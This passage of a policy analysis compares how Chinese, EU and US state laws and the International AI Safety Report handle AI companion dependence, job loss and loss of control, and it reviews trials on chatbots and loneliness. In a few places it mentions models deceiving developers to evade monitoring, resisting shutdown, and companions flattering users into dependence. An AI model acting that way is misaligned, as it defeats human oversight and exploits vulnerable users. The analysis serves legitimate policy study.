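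The Measures did not require the companies to close the whole feature. Zhang Linghan, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, told Southern Metropolis Daily that they did so to be safe, because they had too many agents to check one by one and a tool could turn into a companion if it began to store emotional memories. Zhang considers the vague trigger for intervention the hardest part of the Measures, because no numerical standard defines "inducing addiction" or the point at which a user's distress requires action.

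Officials have also acted against particular apps. In May, a district office of the internet regulator in Hangzhou had EchoMe removed from app stores after Southern Metropolis Daily found that it had sexualised characters and a youth mode that users could skip. Tian Feng, a researcher the newspaper interviewed, said Shanghai's regulator had taken down 14,000 agents. On 20 July the CAC announced a four-month campaign to protect minors online. *AI伴侣乱象调查续* (彭, 2026) reports that the campaign's targets include AI characters that produce suggestive content, and that a later stage includes checks on how users enter and leave minors' mode.

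The published totals reveal little about how often officials use the companion rules. 中国网信网's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), a CAC notice from September, counts 5.61 million deleted items, 49,000 accounts and 2,400 websites and apps. But these figures cover all kinds of AI misuse, including fake disaster footage and vulgar remakes of classic novels. One of the notice's seven groups of cases concerns agents with pornographic or other content harmful to minors. The notice mentions warnings, fines and closures for operators who refused to correct these agents, but it doesn't cite the Measures.

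A month after the rules took effect, a newspaper test found gaps in how companion apps protected minors. For *AI陪伴新规满月* (2026), reporters at the Beijing daily 新京报 tried eight apps. Six let them dismiss the minors' mode notice with a tap and continue as adults. The other two required a name and identity number but no face scan, so a child could use a parent's details. One girl in her last year of junior secondary school had used the numbers of her father, mother and sister. She had three adult accounts and one for minors, and spent at least five hours a day on the app during holidays. In one app's minors' mode, a character went along with a reporter who posed as her lover and called the reporter "husband", a relationship the Measures prohibit outright.

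### Lonely users

Restricting companions could leave lonely people worse off. A teenager who confides in a chatbot because nobody else listens would still have nobody who listens if it were taken away. A second-year junior secondary pupil told 钟 that with AI he doesn't have to fear blame and feels understood. Adults can rely on these systems too. *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (杨, 2026) describes a 78-year-old retired teacher who has spoken to her smart speaker every day for two years. The legal scholars Dong Huijuan and Wang Bin accept that companions meet a real need and criticise the Measures for identifying vulnerable groups too crudely. They would also consider a user's mental condition, which could matter for a severely depressed 30-year-old who is in neither of the specially protected age groups.

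The best reply is that companies that charge for extras earn more when customers find it harder to do without the character. All eight apps in 新京报's test charged for extras. One offered a mode with more romantic tension, free five times a day and then for a fee. Users of companion apps complained that ordinary replies had become worse and that a decent conversation now cost money. Lonely users are the easiest to exploit in this way, so a ban on inducing dependence protects them most. The Measures still allow adults to have companions and even encourage services for the elderly, and the final text no longer bans apps from imitating an old person's relatives.

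This reply defends the text of the Measures better than their effects. Adults who had done nothing wrong lost their characters on Doubao and Qwen because the companies found compliance too risky. When a service closes, the Measures require advance notice where possible, and users have a right to copy their chat records. But those records are a poor substitute for a companion, and someone who depends on a companion might need to give it up gradually. Requiring companies to offer a gradual withdrawal would answer much of the objection without weakening the protection of minors.

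### Jobs: an older law and new promises

Chinese officials were slow to worry about AI's effect on jobs. In an informal survey of about a dozen Chinese AI policy specialists in early 2024, it ranked sixth out of seven risks. *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* reports that when Sheehan repeated the survey two years later, it ranked second, almost level with misinformation. Sheehan calls the surveys very unscientific, but the results fit the official documents. Officials were probably less worried earlier because they had lived through 45 years of economic upheaval in which most people became much richer.

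Sheehan traces the change partly to Wuhan, where Baidu was introducing driverless taxis in 2024. A local taxi company published a letter accusing technology firms of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers, and the phrase spread online after one of Baidu's cars hit a pedestrian. Sheehan also heard that drivers had paralysed the service by ordering and cancelling cars, but he found no record of this. Several influential policy specialists independently told him that the affair had changed official thinking. The labour market was also weak. Unemployment among people aged 16 to 24 who were not in school reached 18.9% in August 2025, according to Stephen G. in *China on AI Job Loss*.

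In its "AI+" plan of August 2025, the government nevertheless aims for AI devices, agents and applications to reach more than 70% of society by 2027 and 90% by 2030. The plan also calls for assessing the employment risks of AI applications, and a voluntary national standard soon added guidance on how to do so. In January 2026 the Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security promised documents on AI's impact on employment, and in March the new Five-Year Plan included a commitment to address that impact. Two months after the ministry's promise, Sheehan had seen nothing concrete come of it.

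The firmest protection so far comes from an arbitration over one dismissal. A Beijing technology company had eliminated an employee's position because AI could do the work. Chinese law lets an employer end a contract after "a material change in the objective circumstances" on which it was based, and the company argued that AI was such a change. The arbitrator disagreed. Stephen G. explains that such a change must be unforeseeable and come from outside events, such as a natural disaster or a new government policy, whereas the company had chosen to adopt AI. The company had to pay 791,815 yuan (about $114,000) for unlawful termination.

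Beijing's labour bureau publicised the case in December 2025 and advised employers to first consider changing the contract, retraining the worker or transferring them internally. Sheehan quotes a state news agency commentary that accused employers in this position of "offloading the normal risks of technological iteration onto the worker". A Beijing lawyer told Stephen G. that the case would guide local arbitrators and could influence other provinces, especially in the north. The case does not set a national rule, but the award is almost four times the highest fine in the companion Measures.

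The reasoning only makes AI an invalid excuse for one way of ending a contract. Companies remain free to automate, and they can still let contracts expire, hire through labour agencies or stop replacing people who leave. Stephen G. reports that sceptics online say few dismissed workers go to arbitration, partly because they fear that a record of it would put off future employers, and that a company that loses may only have to pay what it already owed. The ruling also doesn't help young people who have never been hired, although their unemployment is a large part of the public anxiety. Sheehan guesses that the authorities see such rulings as a way to slow the replacement of workers and gain time.

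More ambitious measures would need money. At the 2025 session of the national legislature, the head of the technology company iFLYTEK proposed unemployment insurance for workers displaced by AI and a grace period of 6 to 12 months before layoffs. A trade union official suggested stopping companies from replacing more than 30% of the workers in any one position, and taxing automation to fund benefits. When China closed coal mines between 2016 and 2020, the central government set aside 100 billion yuan for about 1.3 million workers, roughly 77,000 yuan each. Local governments, which were expected to contribute similar sums, are now heavily indebted. Xi Jinping has also warned against the "idleness-breeding trap of welfarism", so generous support for displaced workers also looks politically unlikely.

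### Control: opinions on agents and ethics reviews

In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the state planning commission and the industry ministry issued implementation opinions on AI agents. The CAC's *Q&A on the Implementation Opinions on Standardized Application and Innovative Development* (2026) introduces the document, whose title pairs orderly use of agents with their further development. Such opinions normally guide officials and industry without creating penalties of their own. Two months later Xi still called for laws on human control, which suggests that Chinese leaders did not consider the May opinions sufficient.

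The companion Measures are less relevant to this problem than the word "agent" may suggest. Sang Jitao, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University, said in 科技日报's *AI拟人化互动服务不得踩红线* (2026) that the platforms withdrew their agents because long-term memory and a fixed persona can create a lasting emotional bond. Agents that carry out tasks without creating such a bond are outside the Measures, even though these are the agents that raise concerns about loss of control. An agent with access to a company's servers but no personality, for example, would be exempt.

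New rules on ethics reviews come closer to a binding duty. Latham & Watkins, a law firm, explains that organisations whose AI work may pose ethical risks must set up ethics committees and review that work. Certain high-risk activities that affect human behaviour, emotions or health also need outside expert review. The firm dates the rules to 20 March 2026, but 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) write in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* that ten departments published them on 2 April and that they took effect the same day. A committee could question plans for a highly autonomous model in such a review, but the triggers that Latham & Watkins mentions fit companion AI much better than a model that resists shutdown.

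The companion Measures require providers to end a conversation promptly when the user asks to leave, and to restrict or suspend a service that presents major security risks. Both duties work only if the provider can still switch the service off. The December draft also aimed to "prevent abuse and loss of control", but the CAC and its partners replaced this with wording that gives equal weight to development and security. China therefore appears to have no binding duty written for catastrophic loss of control, although general cybersecurity laws would apply to some events that might lead to it.

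### Why the results are so uneven

Visible victims explain part of the difference. Jia Weiheng and Long Jiwei, two lawyers who reviewed the December draft, wrote that reports of extreme incidents had increased the demand for rules. CTILS's *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI* mentions a Chinese teenager who became addicted to a chatbot and harmed herself under its influence. Singer and Sheehan found that Chinese policy discussions often cited the Florida suicide, even though China had not had an equally publicised case. Tests for loss of control have produced alarming results, but there have been no comparable victims. Workers who lose their jobs are also visible, however, and Wuhan's taxi drivers did not get a regulation despite plenty of public attention.

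A better explanation is that China already had tools against addiction. It had restricted minors' time on video games and required mobile internet providers to offer a minors' mode, and Singer and Sheehan describe the companion rules as the first use of this toolkit on AI. The final rules mostly kept the familiar parts of the draft and cut back the unfamiliar ones, as we would expect if familiar tools matter. They kept minors' mode, parental controls, algorithm filing and the two-hour reminder, but dropped human takeover and weakened the duty to assess each user's dependence. The ban on virtual partners for minors is new, but Chinese regulators know how to enforce a ban on a type of product for children.

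The same explanation works for jobs, where the arbitrator could use existing contract law, and for loss of control, where regulators have little existing law to reuse. It doesn't explain the timing, because China's 2023 rules on generative AI already called for combating addiction and no enforcement followed. The CAC had the tools for more than two years before it used them, so the publicised suicides probably made the issue urgent.

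Concern for social stability is harder to assess because it can explain both action and inaction. It accounts well for the attention to jobs, since the Communist Party watches closely for collective protest over economic harm. It also fits the first item on the Measures' list of prohibited content, which concerns national security and subversion rather than loneliness. But if stability decided which risks become law, mass unemployment should have received the strictest rules. Sheehan notes that state media also tell companies and platforms not to feed public anxiety about AI. A government that fears panic may prefer quiet arbitration rulings to a law that draws attention to a jobs crisis.

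Cost to the AI industry may matter as much as any of these. The authorities relaxed the draft rules on training data, which would have hurt nearly every developer, but kept the restrictions on virtual partners for children, a product large companies could give up at little cost. Strict limits on automation would conflict with the AI+ plan, and strict limits on autonomous agents would affect a product the government wants to spread. If cost and familiar tools are the main constraints, the first binding rules on loss of control will probably extend something companies already do, such as pre-launch security assessments.

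## How European law, US state laws and the International AI Safety Report separate them

The European Union, California and New York have each enacted a binding duty written with catastrophic loss of control in mind. China still has no such duty. All three built on the largest AI companies' existing practice of publishing plans for testing models for dangerous abilities. All three also have rules on companion AI or manipulation. The American states put these in separate statutes from the catastrophe rules, and the EU puts them in separate articles of the same regulation.

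### The European Union's broad definition and short list

The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets special duties for general-purpose models (those that can write, code and converse) that carry "systemic risk". Article 3 defines this as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, through the models' reach or through foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". It must also be able to spread at scale from the developer to the products that others build on the model. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations has high-impact capabilities.

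Mass unemployment could plausibly meet all three conditions, since better models can replace more kinds of workers. Emotional dependence does not clearly meet the first, because a companion has to be available, attentive and agreeable, and a fairly ordinary model can be that. Loss of control fits the conditions best, because most of the worry is about things only the most capable models could do.

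A developer can't test a model against a phrase like "the society as a whole". The EU's AI Office therefore had independent experts draft a Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety chapter specifies four systemic risks that they must always assess:

- Weapons: the model makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks easier.
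- Loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- Cyber offence: the model makes sophisticated cyberattacks easier.
- Harmful manipulation: the model helps someone strategically distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

Signatories must also look for other systemic risks. The Code's examples include risks to public mental health and economic security, so a company could add dependence or job loss to its own list, though it could also decide not to. Harm that is hard to reverse counts for more under the Code's criteria, which might help the case for including dependence. But so does harm that develops faster than anyone can respond, and isolation develops slowly.

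When a March 2025 draft moved large-scale discrimination off the compulsory list, several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act objected that protections they had meant to be binding would become voluntary. The best defence of the short list is that a developer can measure how much a model helps with making a pathogen, while unemployment depends on decisions by thousands of employers. This defence works less well for emotional dependence, because a laboratory could test whether a model flatters users or pleads with them to stay, even if it couldn't measure the effect on their friendships ten years later.

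Emotional dependence falls mainly under Article 5 of the Act, which bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour. The technique must impair someone's ability to make an informed decision, lead to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and cause or be reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A second ban covers the exploitation of vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a person's social or economic situation. An AI companion that claims it will suffer unless a lonely pensioner pays for an expensive upgrade might well violate both bans, but one that is just pleasant company every evening probably violates neither, even if the pensioner stops seeing friends. China's ban on inducing emotional dependency is broader, because the dependency itself counts as the harm.

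No article of the Act restricts job losses from AI. The Act classifies AI for hiring, promotion and dismissal as high-risk, which affects how employers may use software to judge workers but doesn't stop them from replacing workers with it. The duties for these systems were originally due to apply in August 2026, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

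The other duties are further along. Article 5 has applied since February 2025. The duties for general-purpose models followed in August 2025, although models already on the market have until August 2027. In August 2026 the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models, and chatbot providers had to start telling people that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. The maximum fine for a model developer is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For a practice that Article 5 prohibits, such as manipulation, it is €35 million or 7%. On paper, the EU's heaviest penalties are for harm to people's judgement, but only in the extreme cases that Article 5 covers.

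### California's two laws of 2025

California regulates catastrophic risk and companion chatbots through separate laws that have almost nothing in common. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the first, SB 53, on 29 September 2025 and the second, SB 243, two weeks later.

The two laws use different criteria to decide which companies they cover. SB 53 applies to developers of "frontier" models, which it defines as those trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's figure. Most of its duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates also had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) has no threshold for size or computing power. It covers any chatbot that gives human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several conversations. Customer service bots, narrow video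 game characters and simple voice assistants are exempt. Eichen and Leong (2026) point out in *Adam's Law* that this definition depends on what a chatbot can do rather than what it is for, so it probably also covers some general-purpose chatbots.

The thresholds of harm differ even more. The California law reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, "arising from a single incident". The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. This threshold is far below extinction, and even below the ten thousand deaths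 that Bostrom and Ćirković considered too few for a global catastrophe.

The phrase "single incident" is mainly what separates the two kinds of harm. If a chatbot contributed to 60 suicides in 60 homes over a year, the total would exceed 50 deaths, but a court would probably not treat them as one incident. The chatbot also would not have done any of the three things on the list, since California treats encouraging suicide as a separate offence from murder. Job loss is also excluded, because lost wages are not property damage in the ordinary sense. Under SB 243, by contrast, the duties apply before anyone is hurt, and one injured person is enough for a lawsuit.

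SB 53 mostly requires disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk, and then follow it. The state doesn't set a level of safety, so a developer with a weak but honest framework can comply. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. Most types of incident require death, injury or other actual harm. The exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. That clause is the closest California comes to regulating the early signs of loss of control that TC260 describes.

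SB 243 instead regulates how companies treat users. A company must disclose that a chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled, and it must have a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, which includes referring users in distress to a crisis service. An earlier version, described in an analysis for the California Legislature, would also have banned reward systems that foster addictive engagement and required regular independent audits. Later amendments replaced the audits with self-reporting, and the bill lost some support as a result, according to another analysis for the Legislature. The enacted text doesn't ban those reward systems or mention dependence.

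#### Adam's Law

Less than a year later, California restored much of what SB 243 had lost, but only for children. Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, on 10 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the enacted text. The law requires companies either to determine users' ages or to protect everyone as if they were children. From July 2027, they must assess risks to children before releasing a new companion. By default, they must limit a child to one hour per session and two hours a day, and turn off the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations, though a parent can change these settings. They must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from simulating romantic interest in a child, claiming a special understanding of the child, or "encouraging reliance on the companion chatbot for emotional support".

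These rules are in some ways closer to China's companion Measures than to SB 243, but China bans virtual partners for minors, while California requires reasonable measures against romantic behaviour. Users in China can continue after the two-hour reminder, while California's limit ends the session unless a parent has changed it.

| | SB 53 | SB 243 | Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Model trained with over 10^26 operations; most duties also need revenue over $500 million | Chatbot that can meet social needs and sustain a relationship | The same chatbots, if children may use them |
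| Threshold of harm | Over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | None for the duties; actual injury for a lawsuit | None for most duties; actual harm for a family's lawsuit |
| Main duty | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Disclose that it is AI; respond to signs of self-harm | Assess risks; limit time, memory and emotional reliance |
| Reports to the state | Critical safety incidents | Yearly number of crisis referrals, from July 2027 | Summaries of independent audits |
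| Enforcement | Attorney General, up to $1 million per violation | Injured users, at least $1,000 per violation | Prosecutors, up to $5,000 per child, or $15,000 if intentional; injured families |

California can penalize the operator of a popular companion app far more severely than a developer that hides a catastrophic risk, because Adam's Law counts penalties per child and SB 53 counts them per violation. A negligent violation of Adam's Law that affects 200 children can cost $1 million, the maximum for one violation of SB 53. If it affects 100,000 children, the limit rises to $500 million.

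Adam's Law also appears, from its text alone, to leave a six-month gap in the duties towards known minors. It deletes SB 243's duties, including the reminder every three hours, when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duties that replace them don't start until 1 July. The general self-harm protocol continues during this period.

SB 53 has a different weakness, which is that it protects whistleblowers but doesn't require anyone outside a company to check the company's claims. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (November 2025), by the American advocacy group ARI, argues that enforcement will have to rely on media reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. California has since begun to address this. The Associated Press's *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026) reports that Newsom also signed laws that call for rules on independent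 organisations to evaluate AI models' safety risks and for a registry of financially independent auditors. Adam's Law needs auditors too, so the same profession may check both kinds of harm even though the legislature treats them separately.

### New York and the other states

New York has the same division. Its catastrophe law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, copies California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, including the 50-death threshold and the single-incident requirement. It is stricter in other ways. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and repeated violations carry penalties of up to $3 million each. Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with a new office in the Department of Financial Services and pay a share of its costs. According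 to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed the original law in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The state's companion law is older and simpler. Since November 2025, *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1702* (2025) has required companies to tell users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of an interaction and every three hours after that. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1701* requires reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and refer the user to crisis services. Morrison Foerster's *New York and California Enact Landmark AI Companion Laws* reports that the notices are for users of all ages. Only the Attorney General can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day, and companies don't have to report anything to the state.

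New York therefore requires regular reminders for adults, which California doesn't, but it gives children no extra protection. A January 2026 bill, the New York State Senate's *Prohibition on Unsafe AI Companion Features for Minors* (2026), would bar companies from offering minors a chatbot that flatters them, claims a personal relationship with them or encourages them to "self-isolate". It would also cover chatbots that aren't designed as companions.

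Twelve states had laws on companion chatbots by September 2026. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) found that all twelve required disclosure and a protocol for suicidal users. Colorado comes closest to regulating social alienation by name. From 2027, companies there must take reasonable measures to prevent responses to minors that simulate "emotional dependence or isolation from real-world supports". Colorado's Attorney General has proposed judging these measures partly by how well a company tests and monitors its safeguards. Connecticut goes further and forbids offering minors a companion chatbot that is foreseeably capable of certain harmful interactions.

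A third group of laws covers work. In 2026, California's legislature passed a bill that would stop employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills*, report that no other state has such a ban, that Governor Newsom vetoed an earlier version, and that he had not signed or vetoed the new one by mid-September. Like the EU's high-risk rules, the bill addresses the use of algorithms to decide whether a worker is dismissed. It would not prevent an employer's managers from deciding to replace a whole department with AI.

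### Federal efforts to override the states

Federal law could override all these state laws. In July 2025, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from a budget bill. Nelson Mullins' *New York Laws Raise the Bar in Addressing AI Safety* explains that President Donald Trump's December 2025 executive order created a task force in the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal funding from states with onerous rules. The firm adds that an executive order doesn't have the power of an act of Congress to override state law. In September 2026, Congress was still considering several proposals on AI and chatbots, according to Tobey and colleagues.

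The order separates the two framings. It directed officials to recommend a federal law that would override state AI laws but not state protections for children. Companion laws that protect minors would probably survive a federal law based on this order, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act might not. The exception covers only the recommendation to Congress, so the task force could still challenge a companion law, for example on free speech grounds.

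Under its own terms, SB 53 doesn't apply where federal law pre-empts it, and California can let developers meet its incident-reporting duty by following an equivalent or stricter federal rule. What a federal law requires therefore matters as much as whether one exists. ARI worries that Congress might copy SB 53, which would turn a weak state law into a national ceiling.

### One product under both laws

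Suppose a developer with several billion dollars in revenue launches a companion service in California in August 2027. The service runs on a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, retains information from past conversations and allows teenage users.

Under SB 53, the developer already needs a published framework. If the service uses a new or substantially modified frontier model, the developer must also publish a transparency report by launch, with a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk. These assessments would cover whether the model could help build a weapon, attack computer systems or evade control, but would not have to cover whether people become attached to it. If the developer has only given an existing model a personality and a memory, it might not need a new report, depending on whether that counts as a substantial modification.

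SB 243 requires the developer to disclose that the companion is AI if users could be misled, and to warn that companions may not suit some minors. The developer must also publish its protocol for suicidal users and report each year how many times it referred someone to a crisis service. Adam's Law adds the risk assessment, the time limits and the restrictions on romance and emotional reliance, but none of these cover users 18 or older if the developer has determined users' ages.

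Now suppose that four million adults in California use the service, and that over five years the share of them with nobody to confide in rises from 10% to 13%. With these invented figures, 120,000 more people would be isolated. SB 53 would not apply, because there was no single incident and the model did what its developer intended. SB 243 would not help either if the developer had made its disclosures and followed its protocol, because users can sue only over a violation. The number of crisis referrals might not change, since most isolated people are not suicidal.

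California would also struggle to find out that this had happened. Even if a survey detected the rise, the explanation might be that lonely people were more likely to sign up in the first place. Separating the two explanations would take data on how long people use the service and what happens to them afterwards. China's companion Measures require the first, but neither California law requires either kind of data for adults. The legislators were aware of the wider problem. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Companion chatbots* (2026), an analysis of Adam's Law, refers to a "societal loneliness epidemic" that draws some people to these products. But the legislators addressed harm to individual children, which a court can deal with much more easily.

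### The three groups in the International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report 2026, which more than 100 experts wrote under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, also keeps the two kinds of harm apart, although it is a scientific assessment and has no legal force. It divides the risks of general-purpose AI into three groups:

- Malicious use: someone deliberately uses AI to cause harm. The group includes criminal content, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons.
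- Malfunctions: an AI system fails or acts in ways nobody intended. The group includes unreliable systems and loss of control.
- Systemic risks: harm comes from widespread use across society. The group includes effects on the labour market and on human autonomy, such as weaker critical thinking and reliance on AI companions.

TC260 counts both AI's escape from human control and falling demand for labour as derivative risks. The International AI Safety Report instead sorts risks by what goes wrong, so it groups loss of control with ordinary unreliability, such as inventing facts or writing faulty code. These are all failures to work as intended, but a model may replace an accountant while working perfectly.

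An AI companion that flatters a user into dependence could belong in any of the scheme's three groups. It would be malicious use if the company designed it to exploit people, a malfunction if training produced the flattery by accident, and a systemic risk if the harm appears only when very many people use it. The user could suffer the same harm in each case, so regulators using the scheme would need to know why the companion behaves as it does before they could decide which group applies.

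EU law and the International AI Safety Report also use the word "systemic" differently. The EU's Code of Practice treats loss of control as a compulsory systemic risk and doesn't list job loss, while the International AI Safety Report classes job loss as systemic but not loss of control. A minister who promises to "address systemic risks from AI" could therefore mean either one.

The group of systemic risks has also changed. The first edition, in January 2025, included the labour market, market concentration, the environment, privacy and copyright, but had no section on human autonomy. The 2026 edition includes only work and autonomy. TC260 gave emotional dependence more prominence at about the same time, so both bodies increased their attention to the concern, though they classify it differently.

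### Whether chatbot laws repeat the mistakes of social media rules

Critics of the American companion laws say that legislators are copying social media rules that have not worked. Adam's Law clearly does some copying. When an app store can't supply a user's age, the law relies on the age standard in California's 2024 social media law, as Eichen and Leong explain. Its limits on time and notifications are also familiar from the debate over social media.

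Time limits have a particularly poor record. According to internal documents that NPR and Kentucky Public Radio reported in 2024, TikTok found that its 60-minute prompt for teenagers reduced average use from about 108.5 to 107 minutes a day. Users can also ignore the reminders in SB 243 and the New York law. The limits in Adam's Law could work better because only a parent can change them. But the daily limit covers only chatbots controlled by the same company, so a child who reaches it can switch to another company's chatbot.

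Age checks are another weak point. *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation With State Legislation* (2025), from the American technology think tank ITIF, argues that children will get around bans with their parents' information or with software that hides their location. The Chinese schoolgirl got around age checks with three adult accounts in her family's names. ITIF also argues that bans deprive young people of the benefits of companions, and warns that companies facing vague duties may overcorrect and make companions harder for everyone to use, much as Doubao and Qwen removed their custom agents. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, industry groups objected more narrowly that Adam's Law was too prescriptive and would impose disproportionate costs on startups.

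Supporters reply that the harm is already visible, so governments should act before they have perfect tools. When Newsom signed the child safety laws, the legislator Rebecca Bauer-Kahan compared chatbots to cribs and car seats, which companies must make safe before parents buy them. On this view, governments waited too long to act on social media. The Associated Press also reports that, weeks before the signing, Meta had agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by California and 28 other states that it had deliberately designed features to addict children. The states had sued in 2023, when many people who grew up with those features were already adults.

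The reply is convincing about timing but doesn't justify every rule. Visible harm supports the crisis protocols best, because they respond to the suicides that prompted the laws. It supports the restrictions on flattery and emotional reliance fairly well, since these change how the product behaves and don't depend on a child's willpower. It gives little support to reminders, which have been tried. Adam's Law may eventually help settle the argument, because auditors must describe the testing behind a company's safeguards. But the first audits of existing services aren't due until 2029, and companies with less than $500 million in revenue, including the smaller companion apps, are exempt until 2032.

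## What the evidence shows for each kind of harm

The first audits under Adam's Law are years away, but regulators already have some evidence of how chatbots affect people. Researchers have run randomised trials with thousands of adults, and economists track the jobs of millions of workers monthly. Catastrophic risks can't be studied in trials, so the evidence on them comes from tests of AI models, incident reports and expert judgement.

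### Companion use

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the first large trials, in which OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned each person a text chatbot, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and open-ended, personal or impersonal topics. None of these assignments had a significant effect on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence or problematic use. But participants who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever version they had.

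The trial does not show that heavy use makes people lonely, because the researchers did not randomly assign the amount of use. Lonelier people may have talked to the chatbot for longer. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Loneliness and contact with others both fell slightly across all participants, but *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) notes that these changes may reflect trends in the wider population.

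Following people for longer helps a little in telling whether loneliness or chatbot use came first. Hedrih (2026), in *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*, describes a 12-month study of adults in four English-speaking countries. Lonely people were more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, and doing so may then have made them lonelier. Since the study didn't assign people to use chatbots, a third factor such as a divorce could still explain both the loneliness and the chatbot use.

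In *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026) randomly assigned French adults either to hold at least one personal conversation a day with an AI tool of their choice for 28 days or to carry on as usual. The daily conversations increased loneliness and depressive feelings and reduced life satisfaction, and participants ate more dinners alone. Because the assignment was random, lonely people's preference for chatbots can't explain the difference. The trial had 12,365 participants, half of them in each group, according to Osmonbekov (2026), in *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*. The researchers had set out their design in a *Pre-Analysis Plan* (2026), which left them less room to search for a striking result afterwards.

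Participants generally enjoyed the conversations, as Osmonbekov also reports. This is relevant to the worry that Xin, the Fudan researcher, had about contented users. A person can rate a chatbot highly and still be lonelier at the end of the month, so regulators should not treat high ratings as evidence that a service is harmless.

The French trial can't settle whether the AI or the daily dwelling on personal matters caused the harm, because the control group had no comparable task. Louis Fréget suggested to Osmonbekov that some conversations may prolong rumination. A smaller trial, described in UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026), had a better comparison. For two weeks, 296 first-semester students either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, chatted with a supportive AI "friend", or wrote one sentence a day in a journal. Only the students who texted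 a person became less lonely, and the chatbot did no better than the journal. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, cautions that the students paired with a person had briefly met their partner face to face beforehand, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations.

#### Studies that find a benefit

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2026), in the *Journal of Consumer Research*, reports experiments in which talking to an AI companion relieved loneliness about as well as talking to another person. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can an AI Chatbot Be Your Friend?* explains that the conversations lasted 15 minutes and that the researchers varied the chatbot's manner. A useless chatbot had no effect, a helpful but unempathetic one had a small effect, and a friendly, empathetic one had the largest. In another experiment, participants talked to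 the chatbot every day for a week and reported similar relief.

The simplest way to reconcile this with the French trial is that a conversation relieves loneliness for an hour or a day but doesn't make people less lonely in the long run. But duration can't be the whole explanation. The same review mentions a six-week study in which students given a wellness-oriented AI companion did better emotionally than students without one. That app was designed for wellness, whereas the French participants mostly used whatever tool they picked. A New York pilot with nearly 1,000 older adults also reported a decline in loneliness, and Osmonbekov quotes a bioethicist who said of such relief that "it's not nothing". Isolated pensioners probably have less time with friends to lose. The French average may therefore hide people who gained, the same people China's Measures were meant to help by encouraging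 services for the elderly.

#### Wanting a chatbot more and liking it less

Dependence is a concern as well as loneliness, and laws such as China's prohibit inducing it. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) looked for it directly. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to an AI model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday. The researchers adjusted the model's internal computations to make it more or less "relationship-seeking", so some participants had a warm companion that talked about itself and others had a cold, formal one. They also assigned participants either emotional or political topics.

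In the first conversation, participants found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the difference had fallen to 4 points. But participants' sadness when conversations ended grew over the month, and it grew faster among those using the relationship-seeking versions, who also became more interested in having an AI companion in future. After four weeks, the researchers found no benefit to emotional or social health, and people who had discussed emotional topics were very slightly worse off emotionally than people who had discussed politics (by 0.06 standard deviations).

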